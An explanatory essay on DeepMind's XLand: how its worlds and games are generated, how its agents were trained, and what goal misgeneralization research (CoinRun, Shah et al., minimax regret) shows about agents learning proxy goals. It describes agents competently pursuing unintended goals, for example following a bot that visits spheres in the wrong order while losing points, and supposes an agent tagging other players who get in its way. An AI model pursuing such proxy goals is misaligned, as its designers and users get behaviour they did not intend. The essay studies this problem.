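# XLand and generated worlds: does training on a vast range of tasks produce general goals or broad heuristics?

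## What does it mean for an agent to learn the goal it was meant to learn?

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional playground that DeepMind built to train agents on automatically generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described an agent that trained on 700,000 of these games and could then score in games it had not seen before, including capture the flag. In 2023 DeepMind trained a successor, AdA, on a far larger pool of tasks. Since 2024, neural networks such as Genie have generated interactive environments frame by frame, without a hand-written simulator. Much of this work relies on the unproven assumption that an agent with enough varied practice will cope with tasks it wasn't trained on. It is harder to tell whether the agent has also learned the goal its designers intended, and a high score often doesn't settle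 the question.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training systems to make decisions in sequence. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation, such as the picture on a game screen. The agent's policy, a neural network in modern systems, turns what the agent has observed into an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the designers set up to be high when things go well. This repeats until the episode ends. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when it reaches its target or falls over. Other episodes end when time runs out.

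The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected total reward over an episode, written V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] for a policy π and an episode of T steps. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that earlier rewards count more. Once training stops, the policy acts on its observations alone. Having been trained with reward doesn't guarantee that it will keep seeking whatever the reward measured.

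A task fixes the starting layout, the condition that brings reward, and the behaviour of any other players. The agent practises on training tasks, and researchers keep back held-out tasks to see what it does with something new. Because an agent with only a few training tasks can memorize a sequence of moves for each, researchers use procedural generation, in which a program assembles layouts from random choices under a set of rules. A held-out task may come from the same generator as the training tasks, or it may be out of distribution, meaning that it differs in a way that no training task did. The theory is discouraging about the worst case, in which efficient generalization requires that the different environments share an optimal policy, according to *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In practice, researchers hope that the new tasks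 resemble the old ones in the respects that matter.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game from Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games for testing generalization. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

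Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The more familiar failure is a loss of skill, where the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible. Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed every episode, largely by following an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent competently followed that bot, losing points as it went, and scored far below a random policy. Its observations included its past reward, so it had evidence throughout that something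 had gone wrong.

The distinction also matters for safety, because an agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, while one that has kept them can effectively pursue the wrong goal.

Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal can mislead, and the two groups handle this problem differently. Shah and colleagues ask only whether the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well; they do not require the network to represent the goal, let alone desire it. They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ by the probability each assigns to it. The first probability, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that maximize different reward functions, and the second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over "devices", fixed rules that map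 an observation to an action. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the agent scores badly and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ).

The researchers tested this method on a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a mostly random walk. The test is modest, since the researchers constructed the paths themselves and the devices could see only the type of square in front of them. It distinguishes goal pursuit from a crude reflex, but it is not clear that it would distinguish goal pursuit from a large and clever set of habits. The researchers also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

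The CoinRun agents' wrong goal might have been to move right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. But the critic (the part of the system that estimates future reward during training) gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So two components of the same system, trained on the same reward, had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

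### Proxy goals and the tasks that expose them

Moving right was a proxy goal, meaning a goal other than the intended one that earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or comes up more often. Another of their games shows the effect of frequency. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless.

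Only some tasks can correct an agent that has learned a proxy for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a task non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. A task is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable intended reward by more than a chosen amount C. For example, suppose a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses no reward when the cheese is there, but usually does when the cheese is elsewhere, unless the cheese lies on the only path to the corner.

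Designers vary the training tasks in the hope of ruling out proxy goals. A proxy earns reward only while some regularity holds across the tasks, so with enough variation every proxy should fail somewhere and only the intended goal should keep earning reward.

A proxy goal can survive training if it fails on few enough training tasks. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the total on any task lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training tasks are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing task and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it settles for any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can return the proxy-pursuing policy. On a set of tasks where a share β are distinguishing, that policy's shortfall can exceed βC. Abdel Sadek and colleagues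 prove only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn, and their experiments suggest that it often happens. With mazes sampled from a fixed mix, the mouse kept favouring the corner until roughly 10% of training mazes had the cheese somewhere else, though 1% was enough in a variant where a dish marked the cheese's usual place.

One of Shah and colleagues' toy games shows that a proxy can survive training even when the training data contains evidence against it. An agent on a grid received reward for collecting apples and could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it from monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents that trained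 on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents that trained on 200-step episodes.

Designers have to know what to vary, which is difficult because, as Shah and colleagues point out, many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the pandemic and keeps booking them when its user wants video calls. CoinRun's 100,000 levels had different layouts, but the coin was in the same place in every level. The number of levels or games, including XLand's 700,000, therefore does not show which proxies training has ruled out.

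### Three accounts of a successful agent

Suppose an agent has done well on a wide range of tasks in which it must, say, get near a purple sphere. At least three explanations of what it has learned fit this record, and they lead to different predictions about a new task.

One hypothesis is that the agent pursues the intended goal. If so, it should find the sphere wherever it is and stay beside it, and any failure should come from a lack of skill, such as being unable to climb a ledge.

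If the agent pursues a proxy, such as "go to the highest platform" because spheres tended to be there in training, it will behave like an agent with the intended goal on most new tasks. But on a task where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different places, it will likely go efficiently to the wrong place every time.

The remaining account is that the agent runs a bundle of heuristics, rules of action that work across many tasks regardless of the goal, such as wandering until something changes, picking up loose objects, or going to look at the other player. Stooke and colleagues described their own agent's behaviours in similar terms, as "generally applicable, rather than optimal for any specific task". Such an agent should earn some reward on almost every task but seldom the maximum. If the goal changes but the room stays the same, its behaviour should hardly change. Its failures should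 not tend toward any particular outcome.

A real network can show signs of both a goal and a heuristic. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top-right region. In new mazes the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the old corner. A simple statistical model using three distances measured in each maze predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. If the agent were weighing the effort of reaching the cheese, a straight line through walls should not affect its choice. The cheese seems to have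 attracted the agent when it was visually close, which looks more like a triggered habit. Yet the researchers also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing a single activation they could often send the agent to a place of their choosing. That is some evidence that the network also contains something goal-like.

More recent work also finds consistent preferences that training did not require. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or one and then another. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. A single score per object predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first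 stage of training persisted after the second. One would expect such a consistent ranking from an agent with goals, but a steady visual pull towards crosses would also produce it, so I would not use the result to decide between the accounts. The result also comes from small mazes, with one type of network and one training run per agent. Still, it suggests that the proxy an agent learns is partly predictable.

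### Following a goal and having one

A CoinRun agent sees the screen but receives no instructions, so it learns what to head for during training. At every step, an XLand agent receives a first-person view and a stated goal, such as being near a purple sphere, that determines when it earns reward. It does not observe the reward itself. Because the stated goal differs from task to task, always heading for the same destination would not work. The agent has to use the stated goal or find habits that work for many goals at once.

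An agent that goes to the purple sphere when that is the stated goal, and to the yellow cube when that is, has shown that it can follow a goal it is given. That is weaker than showing that it has taken on the goal its designers intended. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (what they actually build into training) and the revealed objective (whatever best describes the system's behaviour). In XLand the design objective is to satisfy the stated goal for as many steps as possible. Good goal-following on held-out tasks is evidence that the revealed objective matches the design objective on those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent will do what the designers wish in matters the stated goal doesn't cover. For example, some XLand players carry a gadget that removes another player from the arena for three seconds.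 An agent on its way to the sphere might use it on anyone who got in the way, and neither the stated goal nor the reward would reflect any objection the designers had.

An agent can also learn the intended goal without being able to follow instructions to pursue other goals. A CoinRun agent that fetched the coin wherever it lay would have the goal its designers intended, but they could not instruct it to fetch anything else.

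The two claims also need different tests. To check whether an agent follows stated goals, researchers can keep the world the same, change the stated goal and see whether the behaviour changes to match. They cannot directly change a goal that the agent has supposedly made its own, so they have to change the circumstances instead, especially those that training held constant. An agent could respond correctly to every change of stated goal and still depend on something that never varied in training.

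## How does XLand generate worlds and games, and what stays the same in all of them?

Stooke and colleagues call the starting layout of an XLand task its world, and the set of goals, one for each player, its game. A program generates both under fixed rules. If those rules exclude something, it is missing from every task the agent trains on. The wrong assumptions an agent might learn therefore depend on the details of those rules.

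### Building a world

The arena is a rectangular grid of tiles inside four walls. A tile can be a flat floor at one of six heights, a ramp, or a diagonal piece, and ramps and diagonals each come in four orientations. Stooke and colleagues filled the grid with an algorithm called Wave Function Collapse. It picks a square, draws a tile for it at random, and then adjusts the odds for the remaining squares so that only tiles that fit their neighbours can be drawn. For example, a ramp must join one level to another. When the grid is full, the program takes the largest connected stretch of exposed floor as the playable area. It then rescales the tiles at random and chooses the lighting.

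Next the program adds objects, which come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab), making 12 types. A small neural network with fixed weights sets the probability of placing an object on each square, based on the square's position, height and tile type and on random numbers drawn for that object. The purple sphere may tend towards high ground in one world and towards a corner in another. Because XLand draws new random numbers for each object, a habit like running right, as the CoinRun agents did, should fail in many worlds, although the fixed network could still favour certain kinds of ground overall.

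A world also has up to three players, coloured blue, red and green, and each carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which the target reappears at its starting point.

The layout can make the same goal trivial or difficult. Suppose a player's goal is to be near a purple sphere. If it starts beside the sphere, it only has to stand still. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it and may have to remember the paths. If the sphere is rolling down a slope, the player has to intercept it, perhaps with the freeze gadget.

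Stooke and colleagues produced worlds that were hard to navigate by training a separate agent on one fixed goal, getting near a particular yellow object, while the worlds evolved alongside it. The process began with an open room. At intervals the program copied an existing world with random changes, and the agent played the copy 100 times. The program added the copy to the training set if the agent scored in at least one attempt but in fewer than half, and it removed worlds that no longer met this test. As the agent improved, the remaining worlds came to include long routes, forks, hidden targets and narrow paths that were easy to fall off. Stooke and colleagues drew their evaluation worlds from every stage of this process and added some with central islands or door-like bottlenecks. They generated candidate training worlds in a similar way.

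The set excluded any world where that agent never reached its target. Every evaluation world also contained exactly 12 objects, one of each type, so there was always a yellow cube, for example.

### Writing a goal

Each goal combines predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the simulation. XLand has four relations from which to make them:

- **near**: two things are within one metre of each other (a player is 1.65 metres tall);
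- **on**: a player or object touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour;
- **hold**: a player has an object in its carrying beam;
- **see**: a thing is in a player's field of view or, between two objects, nothing blocks the straight line joining their centres.

Stooke and colleagues list 212 predicates made by applying these relations to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and the coloured floors. Of these, 18 are about holding, 54 about nearness, 74 about seeing and 66 about being on a floor. (Their list has six floor colours, although they write five in the description.) Slabs are the only shape that appears in no predicate, so they can serve as tools or obstacles but cannot be part of a generated goal.

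Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. One goal has two options. Under option 1, the player must hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow sphere. Under option 2, it must be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding that sphere. The reward at each step is

r_g(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s)

where s is the present state of the simulation and φ_ij(s) is 1 if predicate j of option i is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only when every predicate in an option is true. The maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete. Suppose the player is near the yellow sphere with nothing in its beam and can see an opponent who isn't carrying anything. Option 1 gives min(0, 1) = 0 and option 2 gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, option 2 drops to 0 and the reward stops,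 unless the player can get hold of a purple sphere while staying close to the yellow one. Completing both options together still pays 1.

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so a player can collect a total reward of at most 900 before discounting. A player collects more reward by satisfying its goal sooner and for longer.

This form can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not". Stooke and colleagues limited their evaluation games to three options per goal, three predicates per option and six different predicates per game, so that people could understand them quickly. The agent receives its goal as a grid of numbers, in which 1 means that a predicate must be true, −1 that it must be false and 0 that it doesn't matter, together with codes that identify the predicates. It does not receive the other players' goals.

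### One game worked through

Whether two players get in each other's way depends on how compatible their goals are. Stooke and colleagues measure this by listing a game's predicate states, which are the combinations of true and false that its predicates can take. In one of their simplest games, player 1 has to hold the yellow sphere and player 2 has to be near the yellow pyramid. These two predicates give four states.

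| Player 1 holds the yellow sphere | Player 2 is near the yellow pyramid | Who earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither |
| Yes | No | Player 1 |
| No | Yes | Player 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Exploration difficulty is the share of states in which nobody earns reward. Here that is one state in four. Competitiveness is the share of rewarding states in which some players earn reward and others don't. Somebody earns reward in three of the four states, and in two of those three only one player does, so competitiveness is 2/3.

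That is high for two players who have no reason to fight, since one can hold the sphere while the other stands by the pyramid. The formula weights every state equally and doesn't account for why a player gets no reward. In hide and seek, the seeker earns reward while it sees the hider and the hider earns reward otherwise, so exactly one player earns reward at every moment. This gives the game a competitiveness of 1 and an exploration difficulty of 0. If both players want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere, they always earn reward together, so competitiveness is 0 and exploration difficulty is 1/2.

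Exploration difficulty can mislead in a similar way. A player moving at random will rarely pick up the yellow sphere, so two untrained players would probably spend most of a real episode in the table's top row. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a puzzle about arranging three cubes, where the logic is simple but very few physical arrangements bring reward.

The generator varies how competitive and balanced its games are, so that it doesn't keep producing the same sort. Balance measures whether the players' goals are equally favourable. Goals drawn at random almost never make a fully competitive game, so the generator starts from a random game and edits one player's goal, for instance by reversing a predicate or copying an option from the opponent. It keeps edits that bring the game closer to a chosen level of competitiveness and balance. For a third player, it mixes options from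 the first two goals and reverses some of the predicates.

### Counting the tasks

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ different terrains. They counted a terrain only if at least half of it formed a region where a player could get from any point to any other but could not leave. To make the estimate, they gave random heights to every other square and found that about 0.07% of 200,000 samples at this size formed a single connected region. They then reasoned that ramps and floors could always fill the gaps. The estimate leaves out the placement of objects and players, which multiplies the number of worlds.

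They estimate that there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games, assuming three options per goal, three predicates per option and about 200 predicates, each of which a player can satisfy independently. The last assumption is generous, because a cube on the white floor is not usually on the blue floor as well. Both totals are rough, and the published formula for games gives a number closer to 10³⁴ from the same inputs. The formula also counts a game about a yellow sphere and the same game about a purple one as two games, though Stooke and colleagues expect colour to make a negligible difference to difficulty.

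The variety goes beyond colour, because the same goal can require quite different behaviour depending on the world and the other player. Suppose two players each have the goal of holding a purple or yellow sphere. In an open room, the best plan is to go to the nearer sphere. If the only visible sphere is on a high ledge, the player may need to use another object to reach it. If the opponent runs off with the purple sphere, the player should turn to the yellow one. If the opponent tags on sight, the player may need to stay hidden or tag first.

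Stooke and colleagues also wanted the space to be smooth, so that a small change to a task would make a small difference to the challenge. Training can then move an agent on to tasks slightly harder than the ones it has mastered. To test this for worlds, they made up to 30 local changes to 9-by-9 terrains, such as moving a tile, and measured how far the distribution of shortest routes shifted. The shift appeared to stay within a limit proportional to the change in terrain. For games, they defined the distance between two goals as the share of predicate states in which one goal brings reward and the other doesn't. Exploration difficulty can change at most in proportion to that distance. The limit on changes in competitiveness is looser when few states bring reward. These results concern routes and logic, and the behaviour that a task requires can change more abruptly. A single missing ramp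 might turn a short walk into a long detour. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), that small changes to a task's components can sometimes greatly change the challenge.

### What never varies

Stooke and colleagues deliberately kept some things constant across tasks so that what an agent learned in one would be useful in the next. Other things stay constant because of how the generator works. Each constant lets an agent safely make some assumption throughout training.

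| Constant in training | What an agent could assume without losing reward |
|---|---|
| Controls, movement, gadgets and object physics work the same way | Objects will behave here as they did everywhere else |
| Each player has one goal for the whole episode | The goal at the start will still apply at the end |
| The stated goal is always part of the input | There is no need to work out the goal from experience |
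| Reward depends only on the present state | How that state came about makes no difference |
| No region traps the player | It is always possible to get back from a drop |
| Ramps lead to the level where the target is | Enough searching will find a way up |

The features that stay the same in every task matter more than the number of tasks, because training on many tasks can only correct an assumption that some of them violate. Consider an agent that goes to yellow objects whatever its stated goal. It loses reward whenever the goal names a purple object, which happens often, so even a few thousand games would give training many chances to correct the habit. An agent that treats every drop as safe loses no reward in any world without pits. Training on all 10³⁷ games would not have corrected this assumption, because a game specifies goals and cannot add a pit to the terrain.

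Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument about rare distinguishing tasks leads to the same conclusion. If a proxy fails only in tasks that break one of XLand's constants, training contains no distinguishing tasks. Drawing more tasks from the same generator, or choosing among them more cleverly, doesn't add any.

Recent work on other kinds of agent makes a similar distinction. *AgentMercury* (2026) separates the number of tasks from the diversity of worlds, and *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) separates surface variety from variety in the underlying logic and dynamics.

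If something stays the same throughout training, an agent can assume it always will without doing worse in training, but it may not learn that assumption. The goal never changed within a training episode, yet when Stooke and colleagues switched the stated goal partway through an episode, the agent did almost as well as it did with a fixed goal. They suggest that the network's design helped, because it processes what the agent sees separately from the goal and then combines the two. But when they put a chasm with no way out between the agent and its target, the agent fell in.

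The constants also differ in what they could distort. An agent that falls into a chasm on its way to the right object has misjudged the terrain, but it may still be pursuing the stated goal. The rule that reward depends only on the present state has more to do with what the agent learns to pursue. XLand's goal language cannot express "fetch the cube and then put it back" or "reach the sphere without having tagged anyone", because both conditions refer to the past, so no XLand game could reward an agent for doing either. Under the same rule, an agent that keeps still once the scene matches the goal, unless somebody interferes, would succeed at almost any goal the generator could write. This habit would look much like a commitment to the goal.

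XLand gives agents their goals by design, but a later environment does not. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) describes two-dimensional grid tasks with goals and rules modelled on XLand's. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in XLand-MiniGrid receives neither the goal nor the rules as input, and gets a single reward at the end of an episode if it has met the goal. It has to infer what to do from the objects around it and what happens when it acts on them. XLand agents never needed to infer their goals, so their training gave them no direct practice in working out what somebody wants.

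If only its goals change, an agent can get by with fixed expectations about how things work. *XLand-MiniGrid* argues that highly adaptive agents need changing dynamics as well as changing goals, so it also varies the rules by which objects transform one another. The first XLand had no such rules, so a purple sphere placed beside a black cube stayed a purple sphere. DeepMind had already added them in XLand 2.0, before XLand-MiniGrid. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how these rules, which are sometimes hidden from the player, make objects disappear and others appear in their place.

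## How was the XLand agent trained, and which tasks did it actually see?

The XLand generator can write more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and the agent met a tiny fraction of them. According to DeepMind's announcement, each agent in the last round of training played about 700,000 unique games in 4,000 unique worlds. These combined into 3.4 million unique tasks, on which the agent took 200 billion steps. (The progress chart in the same announcement stops at 152 billion steps, without explanation.)

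| Part of a task | What XLand allows | What a final agent trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Game | More than 10³⁷ with two players | About 700,000 |
| World | More than 10¹⁶ terrains on a 9-by-9 grid, before placing objects | About 4,000 |
| Other players | Any behaviour | An idle player, a random player and the best agent from each earlier round |

That averages about 850 tasks per world and about 65 two-minute episodes per task. The CoinRun agents had 25 times as many layouts, but only one object to fetch. An XLand agent faced hundreds of different goals in the same world, which does discourage habits that ignore the stated goal.

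Stooke and colleagues kept the test games and worlds out of training. Their program rejected any training world that matched a test world. It also rejected any training game that matched a test game, even if the two matched only after swapping the colours of the objects. The test tasks are still made from the same parts as the training tasks, so a good score on them shows that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar things.

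### Which tasks got through

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training at any given moment. If the agent never earns reward on a task, the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and if it nearly always earns the maximum, there is little left to improve. Stooke and colleagues therefore put a filter between the generator and the agent. For each proposed task, the agent played ten episodes, and so did a control player that chose its actions at random. The agent trained on the task only if it passed three tests:

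- **The agent has not already solved it.** Pr[R_agent > m_s] < m_solved, where R is the total reward in an episode, from 0 to 900.
- **The agent does better than the random player.** Pr[R_agent > R_random + m_>] > m_>cont.
- **The random player does poorly.** V_random < m_cont, where V is the average total reward.

The five m values are thresholds. In the paper's examples, m_s = 450 and m_solved = 0.1, so a single attempt scoring above 450 rules a task out. With m_> = 2 and m_>cont = 0.9, the agent has to beat the random player by more than 2 in all ten attempts. With m_cont = 5, the random player has to average less than 5.

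Suppose a task's goal is to hold a purple sphere at the top of a ramp. The task passes the filter if the agent scores between 30 and 400 on every attempt and the random player scores nothing. Once the agent can score 500, the task no longer passes. A goal like "don't be near the yellow cube" would probably never pass, because a player moving at random satisfies it most of the time. So the filter favours tasks in which reward depends on doing something in particular.

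The task filter does not check whether the agent got its reward by following the stated goal. An agent that picks up every loose object and carries it around will beat a random player on many tasks, and those tasks will pass.

The second test could also keep a proxy goal from being corrected. Suppose an agent heads for high ground whenever its goal mentions a sphere. In a world where the sphere is at the bottom, it earns nothing and does no better than the random player. With the example thresholds, the filter would reject this task as too hard, although it is a distinguishing task and could have corrected the agent. Choosing tasks by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own, would tend to keep it. Stooke and colleagues don't report whether the filter removed tasks of this kind. Training began with much looser thresholds than the examples. The agent had to beat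 the random player by the required margin in only one of ten attempts, and it could score above 375 in nine of them. Under those thresholds, a proxy-pursuing agent that occasionally reached the sphere by chance would still have trained on the task.

The filter changed the mix of tasks as the agents improved. From the third round of training onwards, the agents faced stronger opponents and more competitive games with fewer options, and they had to change more predicates before earning any reward. This progression came from applying the same three tests to better agents rather than from explicit programming, though the test thresholds also changed.

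### Adjusting the filter

A filter threshold that helps an agent early in training can hold it back later. Stooke and colleagues therefore used population-based training, in which several agents train in parallel with different settings and the better ones periodically replace the worse ones. Each agent had its own filter thresholds and learning rate.

A perfect player might collect 800 points in one game and 50 in another, so to compare agents, the researchers divided each agent's score on a game by an estimate of the best achievable score. They based that estimate on the strongest mixture of agents they had trained so far. Then they ranked the games from the agent's worst to its best. An agent with a 10th-percentile score of 0.4 gets at least 40% of the estimated best score on about nine games in ten.

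After the first 500 million steps, the program checked every 100 million steps whether one agent should replace another. In the later rounds, the replacement had to score at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, and its three scores together had to be more than 1% higher. The program then copied the stronger agent's network weights, settings and current training tasks over the weaker agent's. Each setting had a 50% chance of a small random change, such as multiplying or dividing the learning rate by 1.2.

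The researchers ran these comparisons on a separate validation set, whose tasks were never used for training but did influence which agents were kept. The comparisons ignored each agent's scores above its median, so an agent gained no advantage from improving on its best games. Selection therefore favoured breadth over expertise, which may partly explain the final agent's general-purpose behaviours. However, the learning algorithm still rewarded every extra point on the training tasks.

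### Five generations

Stooke and colleagues ran this process five times and call each run a generation. The best agent from each generation became a teacher for the next one, an extra player to train against, and part of the estimate of the best achievable score. New agents started with fresh networks. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests this is because neural network agents seem to lose some of their ability to learn after long training.

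The teaching method is called distillation. The student pays a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the teacher's:

ℓ_t = (1 − r_{t−1}) · KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student)

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and r_{t−1} is the reward at the previous step. Since the reward is always 0 or 1, the penalty is zero whenever the student earned reward at the previous step. The student therefore learns from the teacher how to reach a rewarding state, and learns on its own what to do there. Stooke and colleagues applied this penalty for the first four billion steps of each generation after the first.

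The first two generations also learned from a different reward, which Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that disturbs its surroundings risks undoing a goal that it has already met, and since it can't observe its reward, it may not know that it has met the goal. This discourages it from touching anything. Self reward-play pays the agent for satisfying the goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again:

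r_t^srp = |r_t − r_{t−1}|

If the ordinary reward over five steps is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, self reward-play gives 0, 1, 0, 1 from the second step onwards. The agent gets no reward for staying in the rewarding state. The researchers also set the discount factor to zero at each change, so actions get no credit for rewards that come after the next change. The agent's best policy is to bring about the next change as quickly as possible.

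As intended, this produced agents that earned some reward on almost all tasks, but not much. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of test tasks (its participation), but its 10th-percentile score was only 23%. The third generation was trained on the ordinary reward again and quickly overtook that agent. By the fifth generation, the 10th-percentile score had reached 82%.

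The stated goal stayed the same throughout each training episode, but in the first two generations self reward-play kept reversing the condition that earned reward, so these agents did practise undoing what they had just done. Self reward-play directly rewards an agent for changing things until the status of its goal flips, and distillation passed on the teacher's behaviour in unrewarded states, where an agent would need to experiment. Some of the final agent's trial and error plausibly came from this rather than from the variety of tasks, but Stooke and colleagues do not test this.

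### A network designed around the goal

The structure of the agent's network also suits XLand's goals. The network works from the coded grid in a fixed sequence of steps, although DeepMind's announcement describes the goal as text.

1. The network processes the image from the agent's point of view, together with readings such as whether it is holding something. A recurrent module, which carries information forward from one step to the next, combines this with what it has stored so far. It does not receive the goal.
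2. A small module predicts whether each predicate in the goal is currently true. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers. This side task shapes what the recurrent module stores, and the predictions feed into the next step.
3. The goal and the predictions form a query on the stored information. The mechanism, known as attention, gives more weight to the parts that match the query, and the result is a summary suited to that goal.
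4. The network repeats the query for each option in the goal, as though that option were the whole goal. For each summary it estimates a value, meaning the reward that the agent can expect to collect from then on.
5. If an option has a higher value than the whole goal, the network shifts towards that option's summary. The agent's action depends on the result.

The last step relies on a fact about goals joined by "or". A player with the goal "hold the purple sphere or be near the yellow cube" can always ignore the cube and just go for the sphere, so the best achievable reward for the whole goal can't be lower than for either option alone:

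V*(g) ≥ max_i V*(option i)

Suppose the network estimates 300 for the whole goal and 450 for holding the sphere, which is one way to meet that goal. The estimates are inconsistent, because the whole goal should be worth at least as much as any of its options. If 450 is right, the agent would do better to act as though holding the sphere were its only goal. Extra training penalties push the network's estimate and summary for the whole goal towards those of the better option. After training, the estimates were consistent about 90% of the time on goals with several options.

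Stooke and colleagues put the goal query after the recurrent module so that the network could evaluate different goals without replaying the episode for each one. They think this design helped the agent cope when its goal changed partway through an episode, because the new goal becomes a new query.

One commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* goes further and thinks it misleading to describe the agent as receiving goals in language, because the network has a separate copy of the goal module for each option, which makes the meaning of "or" part of its structure. That seems right. The agent had to learn what "near" and "purple sphere" look like on a screen, and how to bring about the states its goal described. But it did not have to discover that a goal is a list of alternatives, that it can pursue one at a time, or that the truth of the predicates matters. The network's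 design supplied the first two, and the side task supplied the third.

### What happened without each part

Stooke and colleagues tested their method by removing parts of it, in three sets of comparisons. The first covered early training from scratch and measured participation. The second used a setup like the third generation's, with a teacher produced by self reward-play and 20 billion steps of training. The third compared whole generations. Both the second and third measured the 10th-percentile score.

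| What changed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No task filter, no self reward-play and no zero discount | The full early method, which reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps | The agent learned no meaningful policy |
| A plain sweep of eight agents instead of population-based training | The full third-generation setup | Best agent about 20% worse |
| A simpler network instead of goal attention | The version already without population-based training | A further 30% or so worse |
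| No task filter | The full third-generation setup, as the paper's wording suggests | About 65% worse |
| A fifth generation | The fourth generation, left running for the same time | The fifth did better, both on average and for the best agent |

In early training, removing the filter, self reward-play or its zero discount also reduced participation significantly. The percentages for the third-generation setup can't be added together because they have different baselines. Population-based training and goal attention together account for between 44% and 50% of the score, depending on whether the "further 30%" is a share of the reduced score or the original one. The baseline for the 65% is unclear. Stooke and colleagues say only that they removed the filter "whilst keeping other aspects constant", which may mean they removed it from the version that already lacked the other two parts.

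On either reading, the filter matters a great deal. An agent trained without it does much worse, even though its tasks come from the same generator, with the same enormous number of possible games, and probably vary more because none are screened out.

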